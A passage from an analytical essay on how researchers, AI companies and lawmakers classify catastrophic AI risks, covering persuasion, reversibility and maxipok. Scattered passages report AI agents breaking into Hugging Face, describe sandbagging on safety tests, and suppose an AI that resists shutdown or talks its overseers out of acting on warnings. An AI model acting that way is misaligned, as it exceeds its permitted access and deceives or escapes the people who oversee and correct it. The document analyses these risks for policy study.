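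*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorts risks into four groups by source: people who misuse AI, competition that pushes companies and countries to take risks, organisations that cause accidents, and AI systems that escape control. Cultural change can fall under misuse, as when a government floods the world with AI propaganda, or under competition, as when companies automate so much that people forget how to manage without AI.

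Grey and Segerie's *AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by severity, from harm to individuals up to existential risk, and treats their causes separately. It distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether humanity could recover.

| List | Sorts by | Nanotechnology | Digital attack | Cultural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Course of the outcome | Bang | Absent | Crunch, shriek or whimper |
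| Turchin and Denkenberger | Level of AI | A weapon or tool, at more than one level | Mainly before AI improves itself, or as a means of escape | Mainly before AI improves itself, as people come to depend on it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the risk | Absent as a category | Misuse or competition | Misuse (propaganda) or competition (dependence) |
| Grey and Segerie | Severity | Absent as a category | Usually catastrophic | Existential if people can never regain control, otherwise lower |

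Nanotechnology was prominent in 2002 but has no category of its own in the two most recent lists, which focus much more on biological weapons. This fits the state of the science, since biologists already work with replicators and nobody has built an assembler. The lack of a separate category doesn't show that nanotechnology would be safe if someone built one.

Suppose a company sells an AI companion to most of the world's teenagers, and thirty years later hardly anyone wants to make an important decision without one. Turchin and Denkenberger could place this at an early level of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would need to know why the company sold the companions. Kasirzadeh would call this accumulative, since no single event caused it. None of these three classifications requires knowing whether people could ever give the companions up, but Grey and Segerie's does, and so does Bostrom's, which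 would exclude a dependence that people later outgrew.

A list of risks sorted by source is therefore easier to use than one sorted by whether recovery is possible, and it shows whose behaviour would have to change. But it doesn't show which dangers would be permanent. To work that out, readers have to consider questions about each entry, such as whether people could stop the cause and would want to.

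### OpenAI's scale for persuasion

A company's classification can have more immediate effects than a researcher's because it may determine whether the company releases a model. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. It covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, models that can act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

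OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human work, such as a long personal conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model that could match this work would make strong persuasion almost free. OpenAI therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could replace. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a poor article. A "medium" model matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person. A "high" model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling whole countries.

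Under these ratings, OpenAI would release a model only if it rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop it only if it rated "high" or below. OpenAI could not have released a sufficiently persuasive model, even if the model was useless for making weapons.

On this scale, the AI models that out-persuaded champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were probably above "medium", at least in conversations with people paid to take part. The experiments don't show that the models had reached "high", because a country-wide change agent has to reach people and keep their support, and most of the models' effect faded within months.

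### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, in the second version of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a path by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
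- *Severe*: the danger could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the severe harms are "immediately felt", or else they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

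OpenAI borrowed partly from a similar policy by Meta. Three kinds of danger met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also listed "research categories" for dangers it wanted to study but did not yet track, and persuasion is not on either list.

Someone who read the last criterion quickly might take it as a rule that puts permanent losses first. The "or" gives it a different effect:

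| | People could repair the harm | People could not repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Felt at once | Meets the criterion: a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for a month | Meets the criterion: a release of replicators that nobody can stop |
| Felt slowly | Fails: a wave of fake images that people learn to distrust | Meets the criterion: a gradual and permanent loss of human influence |

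The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. It puts a month without electricity in the same class as the end of the biosphere, because both would be sudden.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI wanted to identify capabilities it should prepare for in advance. Asking whether a harm would be sudden or irreparable helps a company decide when it has to act. Nobody has time to build defences once a sudden harm starts, and a late response can't undo an irreparable one, so a company can safely wait and see only when a harm is slow and repairable. This is a reasonable way to choose what to work on first, but it measures urgency, and a harm can be urgent without being permanent.

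OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable", since a rapid and hard-to-follow increase in capabilities might have severe consequences that are difficult to predict. It does not track self-copying AI, which it lists as a research category because its account of how such an AI would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. But an AI that survives on other people's computers and resists every attempt to shut it down is more likely to be a permanent problem than most cyberattacks, which OpenAI does track.

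Under this policy, a danger also has to meet all five criteria, so a permanent loss that killed nobody would fail the severity test unless it caused extreme financial damage. For example, a world government that killed nobody but could never be removed might not count.

### The argument over persuasion

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework partly because many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work with legislators and other companies on ways to label AI-made content. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of people who use them for influence operations. It also wrote that the framework used a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

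OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion failed. Severity is a likely one. A chatbot might conceivably talk a crowd into a massacre or a government into a war, but investigators would struggle to separate its contribution from that of the leaders, weapons and old grievances involved. A lasting change in what people believe might not kill anyone. The risk is also hard to measure. Researchers can measure how far a model moves people's opinions, but a shift of a few points on a questionnaire is little help in predicting whether thousands of people will die.

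In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that the criterion about instantaneous or irremediable harm was the only technical explanation he could find for leaving persuasion out. He granted that the criterion has a sensible purpose, because people can often get through a problem if they can fix it after it starts.

Mowshowitz objected that persuasion could be impossible to stop or undo because those affected, and others too, "would be persuaded not to". An AI at the old "critical" level could presumably also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it had not reached that level. He thought that this problem would begin well below the critical level. He also doubted that society could defend itself against such an AI, even if people knew about it and tried to prepare.

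Suppose an AI convinces 70% of a country's voters to distrust every source of information except itself. It would be technically easy for regulators to withdraw the AI and for broadcasters to publish corrections. But a government that needed those voters would be unlikely to withdraw it, and the voters would not believe the corrections. OpenAI's definition leaves it unclear whether this harm is irremediable, because "feasible" could refer to what people are able to do or to what they can realistically be expected to do. Only the second reading takes account of whether people still want to recover.

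Mowshowitz was writing about future systems, and the fading effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found only partly support his argument so far. It would be much stronger if the same AI kept talking to someone for years, or if most of that person's other sources of information were also AI.

OpenAI could make a better case for leaving persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework than the one it published. The framework helps OpenAI decide whether to hold back a particular model, which works better against some dangers than others. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, keeping it in-house removes that help. The effect of a persuasive model depends much more on who uses it, how many people it reaches and what the users' opponents are saying. OpenAI can observe those things only after release, when it can still close accounts or change the model. A policy that can halt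 development also needs clear triggers, because executives under pressure could easily explain away a vague one.

This is a good reason not to track persuasion in the same way as biological weapons, but not a good reason to leave it off the list of research categories, which OpenAI created partly for capabilities that it can't yet measure rigorously. That list includes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on safety tests. Sandbagging doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it could weaken the safeguards against dangers that do. A model that could talk its overseers out of acting on a warning would also weaken those safeguards.

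Monitoring after release also works best against a campaign with an identifiable organiser. If a popular assistant slowly changed what its users wanted, there might be no rule-breaking user to detect.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats such as self-copying AI, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

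### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI promised another revision of its safety framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of the company's main safety document. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for that document.

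OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, found that Astra met the existing definition of "Critical". On 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". These practices are safety cases, or structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of continuing to train a model. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had given another model the same rating, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

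OpenAI's five criteria from 2025 are probably still in force. Its August announcement covered monitoring, the security of its research systems, and training models to behave as intended. OpenAI did not mention persuasion in it, or say whether it would keep the criterion about instantaneous or irremediable harm. Safety cases could cover any danger, but digital failures led to them, and the measures OpenAI has described so far address digital risks.

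The order of events also shows how much freedom a company has under its own policy. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a "Critical" level. It then rated Astra "Critical" and prepared to release it, apparently before publishing the update. Nobody outside the company could have made it finish the update first. The policy did have some effect, since OpenAI delayed the model and strengthened its safeguards.

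OpenAI deals with persuasion partly through its Model Spec, the public guidelines for how its models should behave, instead of through the framework. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that an October 2026 revision made human agency one of the Model Spec's five core values. Models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This is closer to the worry about cultural change than any count of deaths is. However, OpenAI conceded that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidelines. The guidelines also govern what a model should do in a conversation, so they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to withhold a model.

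### Manipulation in other company policies

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include manipulation. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap but can define catastrophic risk differently.

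The newer document covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this systemic risk area is so new, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

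This explanation is odd because OpenAI had published four levels of persuasive ability in December 2023. OpenAI could answer that it called those levels speculative at the time, and that finding a useful threshold turned out to be harder than writing one down. Even so, it now leaves manipulation out of the policy it designed for itself but includes it in the one it wrote for regulators, without saying how much manipulation would be too much.

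In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The company checks whether someone could misuse a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of those people's interactions with it, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. When it released Gemini 3 Pro two months later, it reported that the model had not reached this level.

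DeepMind's policy weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that companies can't test for manipulation before release. A test with volunteers can show that a model changes people's minds, but not what would happen if a government used it on a whole population. The phrase "severe scale" also leaves much to the company's judgement.

Both companies are mainly concerned with manipulators, people who use AI to push others towards a chosen end. The case of the teenagers with AI companions would fit this description only if somebody wanted to make them dependent. If the company behind the companions and its rivals merely built products that people loved, a whole culture could change without anyone carrying out an influence operation.

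### The European code of practice

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the binding rules of the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

An appendix to that chapter covers reversibility more carefully than OpenAI's criterion does. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The appendix also lists six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk but aren't essential, including harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" and harm that can happen quickly.

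Because these are separate entries, a company can record that a harm would be slow and permanent, or fast and repairable. OpenAI's criterion does not distinguish between the two cases. But the code does not set a weight for irreversibility, so a company might still rank a permanent harm below a larger one from which people could recover.

The code specifies four risks that every company signing this chapter must assess, and OpenAI's governance framework follows the same list. The code's description of harmful manipulation is broader than OpenAI's in that it covers the distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behaviour. It places particular emphasis on long exchanges in which people can't reasonably detect the influence on them. That partly addresses Mowshowitz's concern, because people who don't know their beliefs have been changed are unlikely to try to reverse the change.

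Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the specified four, including risks to society as a whole. The appendix's examples include risks to public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company could therefore include a gradual loss of human influence if it identified that risk.

Two features of the code make that unlikely. First, each company reports on the risks of its own model, while gradual disempowerment would come from many companies, governments and users making similar choices. Every company could truthfully report that its model made little difference. Second, the code covers risks specific to the most advanced models, but cheap and widely available ones might cause much of the cultural change. For example, a chatbot can be a pleasant companion for a lonely teenager without being able to find new flaws in well-protected software.

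The AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It prohibits selling or using AI systems in the EU that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes them significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban protects people whom a chatbot tricks into handing over their savings, but offers little protection to those who understand what an AI companion is and prefer it to other people.

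### California and New York

American state laws define catastrophe much more narrowly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

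The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Gradual cultural harm meets no part of this definition. It may injure nobody, it doesn't happen in a single incident, and persuasion isn't on the list of conduct. Even persuasion that quickly led to deaths could fall outside the law. If a political party used an obedient AI to write propaganda, and a mob that believed it killed 200 people in one night, the killings would meet the requirements for deaths and a single incident. But the AI would not have helped with a listed weapon, escaped anyone's control or acted without human oversight.

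New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" differently. The term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through either such a weapon or an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, so regulators could in principle have added up smaller harms from the same cause. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's, including the single-incident requirement. The law takes effect in January 2027.

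| Policy or law | Size of harm | Role of permanence | Gradual cultural harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | One of two ways to meet one criterion | Left out |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident | Not part of the definition | Covers organised manipulation, without tiers |
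| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", with no fixed number | Not part of the threshold | Covers misuse of a manipulative model |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | One of six contributing characteristics | Covers manipulation, and other changes if a company identifies them |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in a single incident | None | Left out |
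| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | None | Left out |

A harm can pass these numerical thresholds and still be recoverable, as NotPetya was, though its damage was about ten times California's figure. If an AI launched a similar attack without human oversight, the attack could easily meet California's definition, but the damage would fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's framework requires. If an elected government used AI to make itself permanent without hurting anyone or destroying property, the result would meet neither California's definition nor OpenAI's.

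Legislators have good reasons to write laws this way. A regulator can count deaths, and a court can decide whether an incident happened. If a law required developers to report any risk of permanently worsening human culture, the company and the regulator would first have to agree on what counted as worse. A government might also use such a law against ideas it disliked. People who defend narrow definitions can add that a state can deal with AI's social effects in laws other than SB 53, as California has partly done. Since January 2026, a separate law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

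But laws about individual users don't address the combined effect of many conversations on a culture. Sharma and colleagues found a small share of conversations in which an AI could severely distort someone's picture of reality. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, each of these conversations would be a separate event, and hardly any would injure anyone. A law could require large AI services to measure how often such conversations happen and publish the results each year, without classing them as a catastrophe. Regulators would then at least know about any increase while people still had the power and the wish to act on it.

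## Whether unrecoverable harms should come first

A regulator with a small staff can't work on every danger at once. Many writers on existential risk would put permanent losses first, even ahead of far more likely disasters that would kill millions. Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this in 2013.

### The case for maxipok

Bostrom's rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it to people who want to help humanity as a whole. The argument has four premises:

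1. The future could hold an enormous amount of value.
2. A permanent loss would forfeit most of it.
3. A recoverable disaster would forfeit little of it.
4. People should choose the action with the highest expected value.

To support the first premise, Bostrom supposes that the Earth can sustain a billion people for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save

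10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

lives in expectation, which is a hundred million. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to at least 10^52 lives.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that other moral aims matter. Arepo complains that people have since treated it as a principle, and that no one has rigorously defended this stronger version.

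### How large the future is likely to be

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's way of adding up value for the sake of argument, but disputes the sums. The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it avoids the catastrophe in question. In fact, every later century brings risks of its own. If the chance of extinction is *r* in each century, the expected number of further centuries is

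(1 − r) / r

With a billion lives per century, as in Bostrom's example, the future shrinks dramatically:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 99 billion |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 1 trillion |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 10 million billion |

This is a problem for people who argue for maxipok by stressing how dangerous the world is. The more dangerous they think it is, the less value they should see in preventing any one catastrophe, since another will probably follow. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

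Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Depending on the model, they put the cost at between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that total risk is 20% per century and that the spending helps only in this century. The cost then rises to at least $250 and as much as $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. If total risk is only 1%, the cost under the most favourable model is $13 to $50, which again makes biosecurity cheaper than those programmes.

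Falling birth rates could shrink the future further. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. A smaller future also weakens the third premise. Thorstad cites other work suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades might prevent 1% to 10% as many future lives as extinction would. A recoverable disaster would then eliminate a noticeable share of future lives.

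These objections are much weaker if humanity will soon reach a state of permanently low risk, perhaps by settling many planets. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a small chance of reaching that state keeps the expected value of the future enormous. For example, a 1% chance of 10^16 lives has an expected value of 10^14 lives, far more than any other figure in the table except Bostrom's.

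The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it makes the case for maxipok depend on an unlikely and very large payoff whose probability nobody can measure. Thorstad's own calculations are also incomplete for this purpose, because he models only extinction and leaves open how to value preventing a permanent dictatorship.

### Futures that are neither ruined nor ideal

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects maxipok. The rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, an assumption the paper calls *Dichotomy*. If many futures lie in between, someone who focuses only on avoiding existential catastrophe could miss large improvements or even do harm.

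In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural variety, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction.

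The paper separates an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on the futures that avoid one. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. For an action x, compared with a baseline b, the total change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

If a future without the world government is worth 100, this gives

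(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The government gains one point by preventing extinction and loses five by making every surviving future worse.

There are three possible defences of Dichotomy. First, decent societies might keep improving until they came close to the ideal. But an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Second, there might be a limit to how good a future can be, which any decent civilisation would nearly reach. But there is probably no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so terrible futures could still differ greatly from one another. Third, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use, making every other future almost worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this last claim, but points out that rival groups could divide the resources.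 If one group used a third of them well and the rest wasted theirs, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

A defender of maxipok can reply that a rule of thumb needs to work only most of the time. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about the ideal society can still agree to avoid extinction. But according to the paper, some lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. If so, exceptions to the rule could be common, and some would be cultural. A permanent 5% loss is far below the threshold in Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, yet in this example it outweighs a 1% risk of extinction.

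### Present victims and duties to them

A million deaths in a disaster would equal one ten-billionth of 10^16 future lives. Bostrom suggests that one might even argue for the tiniest reduction in existential risk over the certain saving of a billion lives, although he notes unsolved problems with extremely small probabilities. Cremer and Kemp object that the field depends on moral views most people don't share, and for them this is a reason for concern about present victims. A small group of researchers could give the victims of a recoverable disaster very low priority on grounds that those victims would reject.

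Many philosophers also deny that adding up value settles what people should do, and Thorstad lists several of their positions. Some think nobody has a reason to create happy people merely because they would be happy. Some think people may give their own projects extra weight, and others think duties to repair past wrongs come before improving the distant future. For example, a company whose AI system disabled a hospital would owe the injured patients compensation. It could not meet that duty by giving the same money to research on stopping replicators, even if the research did more good in expectation.

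Duty can also be a reason to prevent existential catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics partly on a commitment to humanity's future as a project that many generations share. Someone who feels bound to pass on what earlier generations built would not want their own generation to lose it.

Preventing extinction would matter even if future people counted for nothing. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than most governments plan for. The objections about present victims therefore barely weaken the case for reducing substantial risks of extinction. They are much stronger against neglecting people in need today to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly, or to prevent a permanent loss that would harm only people not yet born.

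Given the objections to the four premises, the permanence of a harm is a strong but not always decisive reason to give it priority. Priority also depends on how likely the harm is, how much would be lost, and what people owe one another now.

### Ranking three invented scenarios

Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe, p, by the chance that humanity fails to recover, 1 − Q, gives a rough ranking of catastrophes by their risk of permanent loss. The figures below are invented for illustration. "Cultural disempowerment" means a severe loss of human influence over culture, which people may or may not regain. The last column is based on the assumption that the digital attack kills five million people and that the replicators kill eight billion if humanity fails to recover.

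| Scenario | p | Q | Risk of permanent loss | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | 10% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 500,000 |
| Replicator disaster | 0.01% | 5% | 0.0095% | 760,000 |
| Cultural disempowerment | 20% | 99% | 0.2% | 0 |

Cultural disempowerment ranks first by a factor of 20, although recovery from it is very likely and nobody dies. The digital attack and the replicators rank almost equally, because the digital attack is a thousand times as likely but about a thousand times easier to recover from. Ranking the scenarios by expected deaths would put the replicators first and cultural disempowerment last.

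Now raise the cultural Q from 99% to 99.99%. The risk becomes

20% × 0.01% = 0.002%

and cultural disempowerment drops from first place to last. It would draw level with the digital attack at a Q of 99.95%.

No evidence available today could distinguish these values. Being 95% confident that recovery fails less than once in 10,000 times would require about 30,000 comparable cases without a failure. Nobody has observed even one civilisation lose its culture to AI and try to recover it. Recovery from a digital attack is easier to judge because the evidence on rebuilding includes real blackouts and collapses. The order therefore depends mainly on the chance that cultural recovery fails, which is the number people know least about.

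Studying Q is not always the best use of researchers' time. The risk of permanent loss can never exceed p, so proving that nobody could recover from a replicator disaster would raise the estimated risk only from 0.0095% to 0.01%. Finding out whether anyone can build a replicator would be far more useful. For cultural change, which may already have begun, it is better to study the chance of recovery.

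A larger risk also isn't always the better one to work on, because risks can differ widely in how much anyone can do about them, as Arepo notes. Suppose a billion dollars could halve the replicator risk but cut the cultural risk by only 1%. Spending the money on replicators would do more good, even though cultural disempowerment is at the top of the table, because it would lower the risk of permanent loss by 0.00475 percentage points rather than 0.002.

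### How one disaster can worsen another

The table treats each scenario as if it happened alone. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the term *risk factor* for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it is one itself. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that removing the possibility of such a war would cut total existential risk this century by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so the reduction would be more than one percentage point, which is larger than his estimates for most individual dangers.

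A recoverable digital attack could be a risk factor too. Suppose that the world needs ten years to repair the damage, that the chance of nuclear war in those years rises from 1% to 3%, and that one such war in ten leads to unrecoverable collapse. The attack would then add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of collapse. With a 10% chance of the attack, this contributes

10% × 0.2% = 0.02%

which is twice the direct risk of permanent loss in the table. The attack remains recoverable, but leaving it out of a list of existential dangers would miss most of its effect.

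Cultural change can make physical and digital disasters harder to recover from. Suppose that people hand nearly all technical work to AI and lose the skills to do it themselves, and that this lowers the chance of recovering from a digital attack from 99.9% to 99%. The risk of permanent loss from such an attack then rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the cultural change has a 20% chance of happening, it adds 0.018 percentage points to that risk on average, which is nine times the cultural change's direct risk under the optimistic assumption that Q is 99.99%. The same 0.018 points are also part of the digital attack's risk, because the loss requires both, so analysts can't simply add up the contributions of different risk factors.

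People can also become less willing to do what recovery requires. Containing mirror bacteria, for example, might take years of restrictions on travel and farming. People who believed only the warnings their AI assistants confirmed would be slow to accept those restrictions if the assistants played down the danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. A national computer emergency team, for example, might look for weaknesses in power companies' software and also help restore the grid. An attack that disabled the team would make a second attack more likely and slow repairs. Estimates that treat prevention and recovery as independent would understate this danger.

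A smaller disaster can also reduce the risk of a larger one. Bostrom thinks a major but recoverable catastrophe might persuade people to take existential risk seriously, though he calls this the worst possible way to learn. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did far less harm than a catastrophe would. But people learn most about the kind of failure they have just seen. After a digital incident, they may isolate computers better without becoming more careful about AI companions or mirror bacteria.

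### Repair, insurance and prevention

Backups, spare transformers and trained repair crews are good safeguards against recoverable harms, and insurance can cover part of the cost. The drug company Merck put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. Insurance would not work after a permanent worldwide catastrophe, because there would not be enough unaffected customers to pay for the affected ones, and money could not buy what the victims lost.

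Safety engineers usually improve their methods by investigating accidents and fixing the faults they find. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt, so people have to prevent the first failure.

A recent mathematical study gives this idea a more exact form. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt methods that banks use for bad loans to AI agents that take actions, such as making payments. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee use

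chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Monitoring can limit how far an error spreads, and a bank can make some errors less severe by reversing them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and reversal cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, because no amount of either reduces the risk of the worst outcomes to an acceptable level.

The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is a large part of the conclusion. If a bank holds every large transfer for an hour and a clerk can cancel it, review works because it happens before the money leaves. A payment that a bank can't recover is also very different from a loss that humanity can't recover. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but speak only for themselves, describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

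Nagaraj and Lee also study groups of agents. Suppose a bank runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of making a disastrous payment on a given day. On average, one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures are linked. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is practically zero. If they all run on the same model and a single flaw causes every failure, the chance is 1%, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't lower it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, as well as watching for them afterwards. They also find that institutions left to themselves will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others.

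How well this applies to the three kinds of AI harm depends mostly on speed. Freitas's grey dust would spread so fast that only defences built in advance could work. Review and repair remain useful against most digital attacks. Cultural change may take decades, which gives people time to notice and reverse it. The assumption that review comes too late is therefore least convincing for cultural harm, though it could become true if people stop wanting to act on what the review finds.

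Prevention has its own dangers. A government that tried to stop every small group from building a replicator might have to watch every laboratory, and perhaps every home. Bostrom warns that people could invoke speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. Narrow bans, such as the proposed one on creating mirror cells, are safer in this respect because enforcing them requires much less power.

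### Keeping options open

People who are unsure whether an irreversible step is wise can often wait and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. A developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but one who builds now can't restore the wilderness if it later proves more valuable. They concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible choice should be reduced to reflect the options it removes.

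Suppose a country is considering handing its courts to AI permanently. There is a 60% chance that this will turn out well, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance that it will turn out badly, with a value of −100. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

If a ten-year trial would reveal the truth, the country could wait and go ahead only if the result was favorable. This option is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 before subtracting any losses from delay, so the chance to learn is worth 40.

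Waiting also does harm. If slow courts keep innocent people in prison for those ten years, and this lowers the value of waiting by 15, waiting is still better, at 45 against 20. If it lowers the value by 50, waiting is worth only 10 and the country should act now. The calculation also assumes that the trial is reversible. If the country's judges retire during the trial and nobody trains new ones, the delay won't have kept the option open.

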